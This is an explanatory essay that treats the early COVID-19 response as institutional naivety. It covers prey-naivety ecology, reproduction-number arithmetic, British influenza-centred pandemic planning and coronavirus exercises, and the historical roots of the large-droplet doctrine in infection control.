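# The early COVID-19 response as institutional naivety toward a novel threat

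## What institutional naivety means and how the pandemic began

COVID-19 is an infectious disease of the airways and lungs caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed the virus in December 2019, and by the end of March 2020 laboratories had confirmed it in nearly every country. Public-health institutions responded with two familiar diseases in mind, influenza and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). Most governments had planned for influenza, which officials expected to spread too fast for anyone to stop. SARS, a related coronavirus disease, alarmed the world in 2003 but ended after about six months. The main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, the expert group that reviewed the global response to COVID-19 for the World Health Organization (WHO), gives totals of 8,096 SARS cases and 774 deaths.

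The new virus spread through the air, and people passed it on before they felt ill or without ever feeling ill. Neither model led officials to expect this combination, and many institutions were slow to accept either property.

Institutional naivety is one explanation for that slowness. An institution is naive when it fails to recognise a new threat, or to respond suitably and effectively, because its experience is with different threats. The idea comes from ecology, and people have since raised the same worry about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks with many steps.

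### The vocabulary of an epidemic

Epidemiologists use R0 to describe how readily a disease can spread. It is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no measures are in place. If R0 is 2.5, for example, one case leads to 2.5 new ones, those lead to about 6, and the fifth round of infection has nearly 100. Measures and immunity lower the average, which epidemiologists then call R. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. With an R0 of 2.5, measures have to prevent more than 60% of infections to bring R below 1, since 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6.

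Governments can aim at different values of R. Mitigation slows an epidemic without reversing it, so that fewer people are ill at once. Suppression pushes R below 1, so the epidemic shrinks. Elimination ends local transmission, after which the remaining danger is infection from abroad. Delay makes each goal harder to reach because growth compounds. By the first week of March 2020 the American epidemic was doubling every 2.68 days, or growing roughly sixfold in a week, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a companion to the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response.

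Incubation is the time between infection and the first symptoms. A person in that interval is presymptomatic, while an asymptomatic person is infected but never develops symptoms. According to the reviews that the Panel cites, asymptomatic cases make up 17% to 20% of infections on average. Studies that test people once without following them up mix the two groups, because nobody can tell them apart on the day of the test. Transmission from both groups together is called symptomless spread. Its share of all transmission, written theta, limits what a health service can achieve by finding and isolating the sick.

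A respiratory virus can also spread from person to person by several routes. Droplets are particles large enough to fall to the ground within seconds, close to the person who emits them. Aerosols are small enough to float, and infection by inhaling them, at close range or across a room, is called airborne spread. The size boundary between droplets and aerosols is a question of particle physics that later mattered a good deal. In surface transmission, someone touches a contaminated object, such as a door handle, and then their own mouth, nose or eyes. These routes call for different precautions. Standing apart helps against droplets and washing hands helps against contaminated surfaces, but neither does much against aerosols that have built up in a closed room over an hour, for which ventilation and well-fitting masks are more effective.

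### Naivety in prey

Ecologists call prey naive when inexperience keeps them from recognising a new predator or responding appropriately to it. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* (Carthey and Banks, 2012) also applies the term to other encounters between residents and newcomers, including those between hosts and parasites. The kakapo, a New Zealand parrot, is an extreme case. It evolved without mammalian predators, so it does not fly, it nests on the ground, and its mating calls give away its position. Introduced mammals hunted it nearly to extinction. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) gives the population as 126 birds.

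Ecologists at first treated naivety as either present or absent. Banks and Dickman replaced this in 2007 with three levels, and Carthey and Banks added a fourth, over-response, in *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions* (2014). The right-hand column below applies each level to an imaginary health ministry.

| Level | Prey | Health ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No recognition | The animal does not register the predator as a threat and shows no defence | Staff file reports of a new pneumonia under seasonal illness and change nothing |
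| 2. Recognition, wrong response | The animal freezes in front of a predator that hunts by scent | Staff accept the danger and check travellers for fever, when many infectious travellers have none |
| 3. Right response, done ineffectively | The animal runs and the predator runs faster | Staff trace contacts, but so slowly that the contacts have already infected others |
| 4. Costly over-response | The animal hides for longer than it needs to and loses feeding time | Staff keep a severe restriction in force when a milder one would do the same work |

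Carthey and Blumstein's account of how prey arrive at levels 2 and 3 is the part of the theory that applies best to institutions. An animal may detect a general sign of danger, such as the sulphurous smell of digested meat, without knowing what kind of predator left it. It then does whatever works against a predator it already knows. If the new predator is much like the familiar one, this response works and the main risk is overreacting. Otherwise, the animal is alarmed but responds in the wrong way. A playbook, meaning a prepared plan with built-in assumptions about how a threat behaves, can fail an institution similarly, even when the officials who use it are thoroughly worried.

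*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* (Papacostas and Freestone, 2019) tested naivety directly in hard clams, which burrow deeper when they sense a predator in the water. Clams kept for a week near a caged native blue crab dug deepest. Those kept near a caged Asian shore crab, a species that had reached the area only 25 to 30 years earlier, dug no deeper than clams with no crab nearby. In a second experiment, shore crabs ate twice as many clams at the shallower depth clams choose near a shore crab as at the depth they choose near a blue crab.

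History seems to matter in the field too. Carthey and Banks surveyed householders next to national parks in Sydney about bandicoots, small marsupials that dig in lawns at night. Yards with dogs had fewer diggings than yards without pets, while cats made no difference. They proposed that this was because bandicoots had lived for about 4,000 years with dingoes, close relatives of dogs, and for less than 200 with cats. Frank, Carthey and Banks then ran a similar survey in Hobart, Tasmania, which dingoes never reached (*Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, 2016). The bandicoots there avoided neither dogs nor cats.

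Other ecologists doubt that shared history explains so much. Wooster, Ramp and colleagues (2024), in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, put fox droppings beside trays of food in the deserts of Australia, where foxes were introduced, and of Israel and North America, where they are native. Small mammals became more vigilant in all three places. When the researchers pooled these results with earlier studies from around the world, they again found similar wariness whether or not foxes were native. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (2023) reports that wariness was unrelated to how many years or generations had passed since first contact. These studies measure wariness, not survival, and a wary animal may still be caught. But they do weaken the assumption that inexperience automatically leads to a bad response. Anyone who blames inexperience for the harm, whether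 to animals or in a government's response, has to show that it was the cause.

### How far the comparison holds

There is a reasonable case for applying the idea to institutions. An essay on the London School of Economics (LSE) blog, written during the first wave, describes institutions as past experience hardened into protocols, rules and taboos. People can benefit from following such rules without understanding why they work. But when a challenge arises that nobody remembers and no rule covers, "we flounder". The Panel similarly observes that individuals facing something truly new swing between paralysis and "the temptation to impose our old models on the new events".

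Prey lose their naivety through learning, often in dangerous encounters, or through selection over generations. Bandicoots in Hobart were apparently still naive toward dogs after two centuries of living with them. A health agency, by contrast, can read a report from another continent, debate it and change its advice within weeks. WHO alone issued more than 250 guidelines and briefs on COVID-19 between January and November 2020. Inexperience can therefore excuse an institution for only a short time. If an agency holds a mistaken view for months while contrary findings accumulate, something besides inexperience is keeping that view in place, and a good account has to explain what it is. People within an institution also disagree, so a ministry that "did not recognise the threat" may have had staff who did recognise it but lost the argument.

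The idea of over-response is also awkward to transfer from animals to governments. An animal that hides too long harms itself, whereas a government's restrictions fall on other people, and their severity alone does not show that they were excessive. In *Module 2 Report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, inquiry chair Hallett lists lasting harms from the British lockdowns, among them interrupted childhoods and late diagnoses of other diseases. Hallett still concludes that by the time ministers ordered the first lockdown they had no choice left, because their own earlier inaction had removed the milder options. On that reading, a very harmful measure can result from naivety at levels 1 to 3, and classifying it as level 4 would misidentify the error.

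### When a slow response counts as naive

A slow response reflects institutional naivety when relevant evidence was available to the institution at the time, the institution discounted that evidence because it had placed the threat in an existing category, and others with the same evidence acted differently. Many slow responses have causes unrelated to naivety.

Institutional naivety requires that evidence was available, so it excludes ignorance that nobody could have avoided. Until 19 January 2020, WHO warned that the virus might spread between people but kept reporting that it had no definitive evidence of this. A European ministry could hardly have counted infections that nobody in Wuhan had yet reported. The Panel warns against calling the right course "obvious" in retrospect, and describes the uncertainty of those weeks as radical. But evidence can be available without being conclusive,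 and the Panel also thinks that officials should have assumed person-to-person spread from the outset, as a precaution, until someone showed otherwise. People disagree about how much evidence should have been enough, and the same disagreement arises over symptomless and airborne spread.

Discounting a finding because of a category is the hardest part to establish, since it concerns people's reasons. Good evidence would be minutes, guidance or testimony in which officials dismissed a finding because they believed that influenza, SARS or respiratory viruses in general do not behave that way. Inaction alone is weak evidence of naivety, because a government may recognise a danger and still hold back over money, politics or a shortage of tests, which may be a bad decision without being a naive one. Frank and colleagues considered a similar explanation for the Hobart bandicoots, that they recognised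 dogs but came into the yards anyway because they were hungry. They rejected it mainly because they could not see why it would hold in Hobart and not in Sydney.

Early action by some governments shows that the available evidence could support a decision. Thailand had activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January 2020, and Singapore set up a task force of ministers on 22 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. Most governments had the same WHO alerts and did far less. This doesn't show that everyone who waited was naive, because some early movers will have been lucky or cautious by habit. The LSE essay points to a selection bias here, because after any disaster it is easy to find the people who predicted it and forget those who predicted something else. The comparison is strongest where early movers recorded their reasons for acting.

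### From the first notices to the lockdowns

The dates below come from the Panel, except the two British ones in March, which come from Hallett.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 31 December | WHO's China office notices the commission's public bulletin |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
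| 11 January | China's disease-control centre distributes a diagnostic test to facilities in Wuhan |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese national television confirms human-to-human transmission |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown, with 581 reported cases and 17 deaths |
| 30 January | WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alert, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
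| 31 January | Italy reports its first cases |
| 4 February | WHO reports 20,471 confirmed cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries |
| End of February | 53 countries have confirmed cases |
| 10 March | Italy becomes the first European country to enact strict measures |
| 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency |
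| 16 March | The UK announces restrictions short of a stay-at-home order |
| 23 March | The UK goes into lockdown |
| 25 March | New Zealand goes into lockdown |
| 31 March | The worldwide count of confirmed cases reaches 750,890, well below the true number |

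## Pandemic plans before 2020: influenza and SARS

When the alerts came from Wuhan, governments could draw on two kinds of plan. Influenza plans were for coping with an epidemic that officials did not expect to stop. The plans based on SARS aimed to stop an outbreak while it was still small, by finding and isolating people who were ill. Much of the detail below is British because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could demand documents and has published what officials planned and rehearsed.

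### The influenza playbook

The UK had a single pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in November 2011 and did not revise before 2020. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the Inquiry's first report, sets out the strategy's planning figures. Half the population would fall ill, and without effective treatment 2.5% of the sick would die. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths (67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025). Officials aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

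They did not plan to prevent those deaths. They thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new influenza virus, either where it emerged or when it reached Britain, and they did not count on local measures even to "buy time". Healthy people would carry on with normal life as far as they could, while the government advised them on hygiene and asked the sick to stay at home. Legal compulsion was a last resort, and the strategy does not mention suppression. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the Inquiry that relying on voluntary compliance was a deliberate policy, which the government had reaffirmed in 2017.

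WHO took a similar view in *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures* (2019), its guidance on slowing influenza without drugs or vaccines. WHO graded 18 measures by how severe a pandemic would have to be to justify them.

| Severity of the pandemic | Measures WHO recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Any | Hand hygiene, covering coughs, masks for people with symptoms, cleaning surfaces, ventilation, isolating the sick, travel advice |
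| Moderate | The above, plus avoiding crowds |
| High | The above, plus masks for the public and school closures |
| Extraordinary | The above, plus workplace closures and limits on travel within a country |

WHO's guideline lists contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people, screening of travellers and border closure under the heading "Not recommended in any circumstances", though elsewhere it leaves border closure as an option for small island nations in a severe pandemic. WHO rated the quality of the evidence as very low for most of the measures in the guideline. Good randomised trials of hand hygiene and masks showed a small effect at best. For the other measures, reviewers relied mainly on observational studies and computer simulations. In the successor guideline, WHO (2026) still rates the evidence for its advice on school closures as very low in certainty.

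WHO rejected traveller screening partly because thermal scanners miss infected people who have no fever or have not yet fallen ill. The influenza planners therefore knew that a person could carry the virus without showing symptoms. They were also familiar with SARS, since a team at the University of Hong Kong reviewed the evidence for WHO and the experts met in Hong Kong, which had a SARS outbreak in 2003. Their advice against tracing contacts was specific to influenza and would mislead anyone who read it as advice about respiratory viruses in general.

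American planners were less dismissive of contact tracing. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* (Boumans, 2021) describes an expert committee that the United States set up after SARS and a scare over bird flu in 2005. The committee compared six mathematical models and saw a role for contact tracing early in an influenza pandemic, along with voluntary sheltering and quarantine. It also asked the federal government not to overstate how certain any of this was. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, issued planning guidance with a chart of an epidemic curve before and after flattening. *The Economist* adapted that chart in February 2020, and "flatten the curve" became a slogan for politicians around the world.

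CDC planned for a first wave with no vaccine and perhaps too few antiviral drugs, and WHO expected vaccines to come late and antivirals to be scarce. Planners wanted to slow the epidemic to lower peak demand for hospital beds, and WHO also hoped to reduce total infections.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

The most recent influenza pandemic had been mild. A new H1N1 strain, known as swine flu, spread around the world in 2009 and 2010, and the UK officially recorded 457 deaths. Hallett notes that the pandemic had less impact than a typical influenza season. Much of the country's stockpile of vaccines and protective equipment stayed in storage.

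Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 pandemic, called it "proportionate and effective". Her main recommendation was that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep their response in proportion to the perceived risk. The 2011 strategy followed from this review, and proportionality became one of its three principles, alongside precaution and flexibility. Proportionality meant a response "no more and no less than that necessary" given the known risks. This rule is sensible for a virus like the one in 2009, but much harder to apply in the first weeks of a new disease, when officials know little about the risks and the precautionary principle favours a stronger response.

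Hine also warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner and forced them to drop containment to treat patients. She added that planners might mistake a single worst-case scenario for a forecast. Reviews in Scotland and Wales noted that a mild virus had not really tested their plans. Hallett concludes that the episode gave the UK's governments, to some extent, a false sense of security.

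More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in October 2016. The exercise report noted that people relied on their memory of the 2009 pandemic instead of the written plans. So even for influenza, the disease they had prepared for most, officials were partly working from their experience of an unusually mild pandemic.

### Why isolating the sick stopped SARS

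With SARS, unlike influenza, doctors had several days after a patient fell ill to isolate them before the most infectious period began. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, report that the amount of virus in patients was very low in the first days of illness and peaked five to ten days after they fell ill. Detailed studies of case clusters had found no confirmed transmission from anyone without symptoms. Doctors needed the extra time because patients in Hong Kong were still entering hospital at least two days after falling ill, and the delay had been longer at the start of the outbreak.

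Severe illness also helped, because very sick people seek care and doctors notice them. Health workers could then trace those patients' contacts. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* explains that unidentified infected people are most likely to be among the contacts of known cases, so tracing reaches them without restricting everybody else. Contact tracing had also worked against smallpox.

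British officials knew this. Laboratories confirmed only one of the UK's 368 suspected SARS cases, but the Health Protection Agency studied what other countries had done. According to Hallett's summary, the agency's 2005 report found that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary home isolation could control such an outbreak without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

Places with larger outbreaks used that experience to prepare. In 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East brought MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), another coronavirus disease, to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. South Korea then added spare isolation beds, rooms with dialysis and ventilators, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. After SARS, Taiwan prepared to find exposed people within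 days, test them and quarantine them. Hallett's account of both places is brief and second-hand, relying largely on a statement by Jeremy Hunt, the British health secretary from 2012 to 2018.

South Korea and Taiwan had built their testing and quarantine systems after outbreaks of diseases that spread mainly from the visibly sick, but these systems could also reach people without symptoms. A laboratory test can detect the virus in someone who feels well, and quarantine keeps exposed people at home whether or not they have symptoms.

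### When isolation is enough

Fraser and colleagues turned the lesson of SARS into a simple mathematical condition. Of the R0 infections that a typical case causes, isolating the sick does nothing to prevent the share theta that happens before or without symptoms. The remaining R0 × (1 − theta) infections happen after symptoms appear, and isolation with efficacy e prevents a fraction e of them. The efficacy can stand for the share of sick people whom a health service isolates, or for how far isolation lowers their infectiousness. Adding up what is left gives

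R = R0 × theta + R0 × (1 − theta) × (1 − e) = R0 × [1 − e(1 − theta)].

With perfect isolation, e is 1 and R is R0 × theta. The outbreak then shrinks only if theta is below 1/R0, meaning that each case infects fewer than one person before falling ill. The table covers three diseases, assuming isolation is 80% effective. The values of R0 and theta are round numbers for illustration.

| | SARS | Pandemic influenza | SARS-CoV-2 |
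| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Theta | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Infections per case before or without symptoms | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Infections per case after symptoms, despite isolation | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| R with isolation | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.8 |
| Efficacy needed to bring R down to 1 | 74% | 83% | Impossible by isolation alone |

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues give an R0 of 2 to 4 and a theta below 11%. At the top of both ranges, R with 80% isolation would be 1.15, so the health service would have to raise isolation somewhat above 80%, which is still achievable in principle. For SARS-CoV-2, *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate by Ferretti and colleagues, based on 40 pairs of infectors and the people they infected, that a third to a half of transmission was presymptomatic. Even with a theta of one third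 and an R0 of 2.5, R would be 1.17, so 80% isolation alone could not stop this virus anywhere in that range.

The estimates in the influenza column are the least certain. Fraser and colleagues put theta between 30% and 50%. With an R0 of 2, the resulting reproduction number ranges from 0.88, at which the epidemic shrinks, to 1.2, at which it grows. The R0 of 2 is also an assumption, since the paper gives only an upper limit of 21, from a 1978 outbreak at a boys' boarding school. The paper's conclusion that influenza would be very difficult to control, even with 90% quarantine and contact tracing, has to hold across that whole range.

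Influenza's speed is a better reason for pessimism about containing it. Fraser and colleagues give an incubation period of about two days and an infectious period of three or four. Someone who falls ill at work in the morning and goes home in the evening has already been infectious for a good part of that period. The basic formula assumes that isolation begins as soon as symptoms do, so it describes the best case. Any delay has the same effect as a higher theta, because the patient infects more people before isolation. The case for giving up on containing influenza therefore depends at least as much on how quickly it spreads as on symptomless transmission, and a planner would have to check both again for a different virus.

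In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues still consider R0 and theta a useful rule of thumb, but add that speed, the severity of symptoms and the availability of testing also help determine whether control is possible. Widespread testing matters most when theta is high, because it finds infectious people whom a symptom check would miss. Theta also depends on the response to an outbreak as well as on the virus. When a health service gets better at isolating the sick, a larger share of the remaining transmission comes from people with few or no symptoms, so an estimate made in the middle of a well-managed outbreak will be higher than the value at the start.

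Isolation is still useful if it only lowers R to 1.8. In this example, other measures would have to prevent two thirds of infections to stop the virus without isolation, but only 44% of the remaining infections with it. Contact tracing could prevent some of these, although modellers disagreed about how many. In the 2004 model, which assumed no delays, tracing cut transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective. An early COVID-19 study that allowed for delays had much less optimistic results. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reports that, with an R0 above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped transmission in that study when less than 1% of it happened before symptoms.

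Fraser and colleagues also pointed out that contact tracing in the first few hundred cases directly measures theta, and they urged health agencies to prioritize this in any new outbreak. An agency that rules out tracing at the start loses a good way to check whether that decision was right.

Influenza planners allowed for spread by people without symptoms but gave up on containment. The SARS plans were designed for containment, but they relied on symptoms to identify infectious people. To contain SARS-CoV-2, a government had to combine the goal of the SARS plans with the influenza planners' knowledge that people who feel well can be infectious.

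### Two British scenarios and the gap between them

The British government's risk assessments explicitly separated pandemic influenza from other emerging infections. They described each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and these were the only two for infectious disease. The 2019 version assumed that pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people, and that an emerging infection other than influenza would kill 200 and harm another 2,000. By June 2023, COVID-19 had been involved in more than 225,000 deaths in the UK, over a thousand times the number assumed for a non-influenza infection.

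The low number came from SARS. In 2013 an expert committee on dangerous pathogens described an event of that size as likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Hallett calls it a significant error for the health department to use SARS as the only basis for the scenario. That choice implied that any new disease apart from influenza would spread too poorly to cause a pandemic. WHO's 2018 list of research priorities included "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic, but the British scenarios did not include one.

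Planners allocated resources to fit these scenarios. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England set up a programme for dangerous infections, with four new two-bed centres for airborne diseases. Its staff would routinely test patients, trace their contacts and isolate them, but nobody had worked out how to do this for thousands of people. The influenza strategy covered thousands of patients but did not include contact tracing. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, said that the two programmes ran "in parallel".

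Officials claimed that the influenza strategy would work for other diseases, and the phrase in use was "ready for flu, ready for anything". The strategy names SARS as an example. Risk assessments stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but never received it. It obtained only an interim SARS plan from one health agency, dated December 2003, and an interim MERS plan from 2014 that another agency had marked as internal. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

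### The exercises that rehearsed a coronavirus

British authorities nevertheless rehearsed coronavirus outbreaks at least five times. Three exercises were based on SARS. Shipshape, in June 2003, drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border health checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes in England and Wales. Goliath followed in Northern Ireland that December, and its participants wanted more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread of a virus, rather than how to deal with the consequences. Bennachie, held in Scotland in 2004, reached similar conclusions to Shipshape. Two later exercises were based on MERS: Alice in England in February 2016, and Iris in Scotland in March 2018.

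Of the exercises, Exercise Alice dealt with decisions closest to those of 2020. Its scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled MERS the year before. They debated whether to restrict the movements of people who had been exposed or who had no symptoms, whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether to use hotels for it. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan for expanding laboratory testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

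The health department never assigned these actions to anyone. Wormald told the Inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them, but they did not write the South Korean briefing or plan for quarantine. In its own review in September 2020, the department acknowledged that understanding Asian responses better might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

Simple inexperience is a poor explanation for the British gap, since officials had discussed nearly all the relevant measures together four years earlier. They thought about coronaviruses only within the part of the system that dealt with small outbreaks, which fits institutional naivety. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, could not recall any debate about including other kinds of pandemic in the strategy. But one would also expect no such debate in a busy department with other priorities, and Hallett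 writes that the Inquiry heard no adequate explanation of why the gap existed. Alice was also small, and even if the department had completed all 12 actions, it would still have had to expand a system designed for hundreds of contacts to cover a whole country.

### The wrong pandemic

Hallett's best-known finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the biggest predictable pandemic risk, but objects to planning that left out almost everything else.

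Hancock argued that the choice of virus was a smaller mistake than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with the disastrous effects of a pandemic instead of preventing them. He had an obvious interest in blaming an inherited doctrine, since he had been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months before the pandemic, and Hallett names him among those who share the blame for leaving its flaws in place. Still, the planning figures support his argument. A strategy for coping with hundreds of thousands of deaths, with no serious thought about how to avoid them, would have been a poor response to severe influenza as well. Hallett also lists the failure to consider prevention among the strategy's flaws, alongside the focus on a single type of pandemic.

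It matters which mistake was larger, because officials who had only expected the wrong virus could have corrected themselves once Chinese scientists identified a coronavirus. That news would not have corrected a belief that no respiratory pandemic can be stopped. The belief extended beyond British health officials. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for a population staying at home for months, and that nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it. In East Asia, by contrast, Hallett found a belief that the right infrastructure could halt a virus.

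The usual measures of readiness showed none of this. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was one of the best-prepared countries, and its ranking in that year's Global Health Security Index supported that view. The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when the pandemic came, so we don't know from experience how well it would have worked.

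## Why infection control assumed large droplets, 1910 to 2019

The plans for influenza and SARS dealt mainly with whom to isolate and what to close. How infections spread from person to person was a matter for infection prevention and control (IPC), the hospital discipline that sets rules on masks, isolation and hygiene. IPC specialists usually assumed that respiratory viruses spread through large droplets from coughs and sneezes, and through the surfaces those droplets contaminate. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang et al.) describes this as the main view of the past century. If this view is right, a metre or two of distance is usually enough protection, and only a few diseases require respirators and specially ventilated rooms.

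The fullest history of this view comes from its opponents. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace it back to 1910. Several of the 23 authors had argued since early 2020 that COVID-19 was airborne, against WHO's public denials, and wanted to explain the resistance they had met. A shorter history by Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), *How did we get here*, is not an independent check, because four of its five authors also worked on the longer one. Social Science Space's *There’s Something In the Air…But Is It a Virus?* (2024) raises the worry that histories of disease can be "Whig history", a story of progress told to win an argument in the present, rather than a reconstruction of what people thought in their own terms. The 1910 book where this history begins survives, and its claims are more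 careful than its critics suggest.

### Chapin's case against the air

For most of recorded history, doctors blamed epidemics on foul air, or miasma. By 1900 they knew that cholera spread through water and malaria through mosquitoes, but many people still feared the air of a sickroom. Charles Chapin, who ran the health department of Providence, Rhode Island, thought this fear was misplaced. In *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910), he argued that most contagious disease spreads by "contact infection", the fairly direct transfer of fresh secretions, for example on fingers or a shared drinking cup. When people caught a disease just by being close together, he thought visible spray from the mouth was a better explanation than floating particles.

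Chapin had a good deal of evidence and added more in a second edition in 1912. In Providence he followed 4,306 families who shared a house with a family that had scarlet fever. Only 6.8% of them caught it, mostly within days of the first report, before anyone had isolated the patient. A British influenza study of several thousand deep-sea fishermen and 400 lighthouse keepers found cases only after contact with the sick or within two or three days of leaving shore. About a dozen researchers had tested ordinary exhaled breath for bacteria and found none.

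Most of these findings are evidence against infection drifting between houses, floors or ships, but they reveal little about spread between two people in the same room. Some of the hospital evidence was also weaker than Chapin thought. Over ten years at a children's hospital in Paris, where staff took strict precautions against contact but left the wards open, 139 introductions of measles led to 115 further infections. Chapin counted this as a success because it was less than a third of the earlier number, but infections despite these precautions were also a reason to ask whether measles spread through the air.

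Chapin also had a practical motive. He wanted people to wash their hands and stop sharing cups and towels, and he complained that nobody would learn to do so while "firmly convinced that the air is the chief vehicle of infection". That gave him a reason to hope the air was harmless, but no evidence that it was. Jimenez and colleagues think this motive led him to overstate his case by treating a lack of proof that air spreads disease as grounds for health officers to disregard it.

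Chapin's rule for doubtful cases outlasted most of his data. He considered contact the most obvious route, so anyone who proposed another had to prove it: "The burden of proof rests on those who make the assumption." Recent experience made this rule reasonable. Officials had blamed yellow fever on infected mattresses, cloth and ships' ballast, and had spent millions on disinfection and interrupted trade, before researchers showed that mosquitoes carried it. Chapin concluded that circumstantial evidence about transmission can mislead, but he applied this lesson much more strictly to airborne spread than to contact.

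Chapin, however, called his conclusions largely tentative, warned against generalising too far, and allowed that some diseases might turn out to spread mainly through the air. He wanted the government to spend money on unsolved problems, including the role of air, instead of on meat inspection. In the same book, which did most to establish the droplet doctrine, he also insisted that healthy carriers and unrecognised cases were a main reason why isolating the sick so often failed.

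Some of Chapin's contemporaries disagreed with him about particular diseases. He reported that most of the English hospital superintendents who had tried treating measles patients in shared wards thought measles could travel through the air. *Aerial Conveyance of Infectious Diseases* (1914), an article in the journal *The Hospital*, describes a two-year trial by Thomson and Price at a fever hospital in Tottenham. They put patients with different infections in one well-ventilated ward and gave each bed its own gown, utensils and pen. They concluded that scarlet fever and diphtheria were not airborne, but that measles and chickenpox might be airborne in the first days of illness. Health officials did not adopt the same view of measles and chickenpox until the 1980s.

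### The Wellses and Langmuir

William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, and Mildred Wells, a physician, reopened the question in the 1930s. William Wells worked out that a droplet leaving the mouth either reaches the ground while still wet or dries out first, leaving a residue that floats. He put the dividing line at a diameter of about 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

The Wellses then tested the idea in schools. They installed ultraviolet lamps high on classroom walls, where the light could disinfect rising air without reaching the children, and saw far less measles and chickenpox. Later trials elsewhere had mixed results, which many took as evidence against airborne infection, and critics accused the Wellses of reviving the miasma theory. Jimenez and colleagues suggest instead that the later trials were less successful because the children also spent hours together in places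 without lamps, such as school buses, whereas children in the successful trials shared indoor air only at school. This explanation is plausible, though they proposed it long after the trials.

The most influential sceptic was Alexander Langmuir, who in 1949 became the first head of epidemiology at what is now the CDC and later called Chapin "the greatest American epidemiologist". During the Second World War, Langmuir worked on preventing respiratory disease among American soldiers. In one study, researchers reduced crowding in barracks to see whether illness fell. Langmuir reasoned that extra space would help if large droplets spread the infection, but not if it was airborne. Illness fell, and he took this as support for droplets. In 1951 he told public health students that it "remains to be proved" that airborne infection matters in naturally occurring disease.

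### Why closeness does not identify the route

Langmuir's argument had been in use since Chapin's time, and infection prevention and control (IPC) specialists were still using it in 2020. They reasoned that people catch respiratory infections most easily at close range, and large droplets reach only people at close range, so large droplets carry the infection.

The conclusion does not follow, because exhaled aerosol also thins out with distance. Like cigarette smoke, it is most concentrated at the mouth and becomes more dilute as it mixes with the air of the room, so someone half a metre away inhales far more of it than someone across the room. Infection would therefore be more common at close range whether droplets or aerosol spread the disease, and we cannot tell from that pattern which explanation is correct. The barracks study has the same flaw, since moving soldiers apart also reduces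 the amount of aerosol each inhales from his neighbour.

When Chapin argued against claims that smallpox drifted out of hospitals, he pointed out that an airborne infection should be strongest near its source and weaken with the square of the distance. Langmuir's test of the barracks assumed nearly the opposite. In the intervening decades, "airborne" had come to mean "at long range", which made airborne infection at close range almost impossible to recognise.

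Physics also supports droplet transmission less than the doctrine suggests. According to Jimenez and colleagues, a droplet produced by talking has to be wider than about 300 micrometres to cross a gap of 0.6 metres and hit another person, because smaller ones lack the momentum. They also cite a review by Chen and colleagues, published around the start of the pandemic, that found no direct evidence that any disease spreads by large droplets. This does not rule out droplet infection, but it shows that the droplet route was accepted without the kind of evidence that sceptics demanded for airborne transmission.

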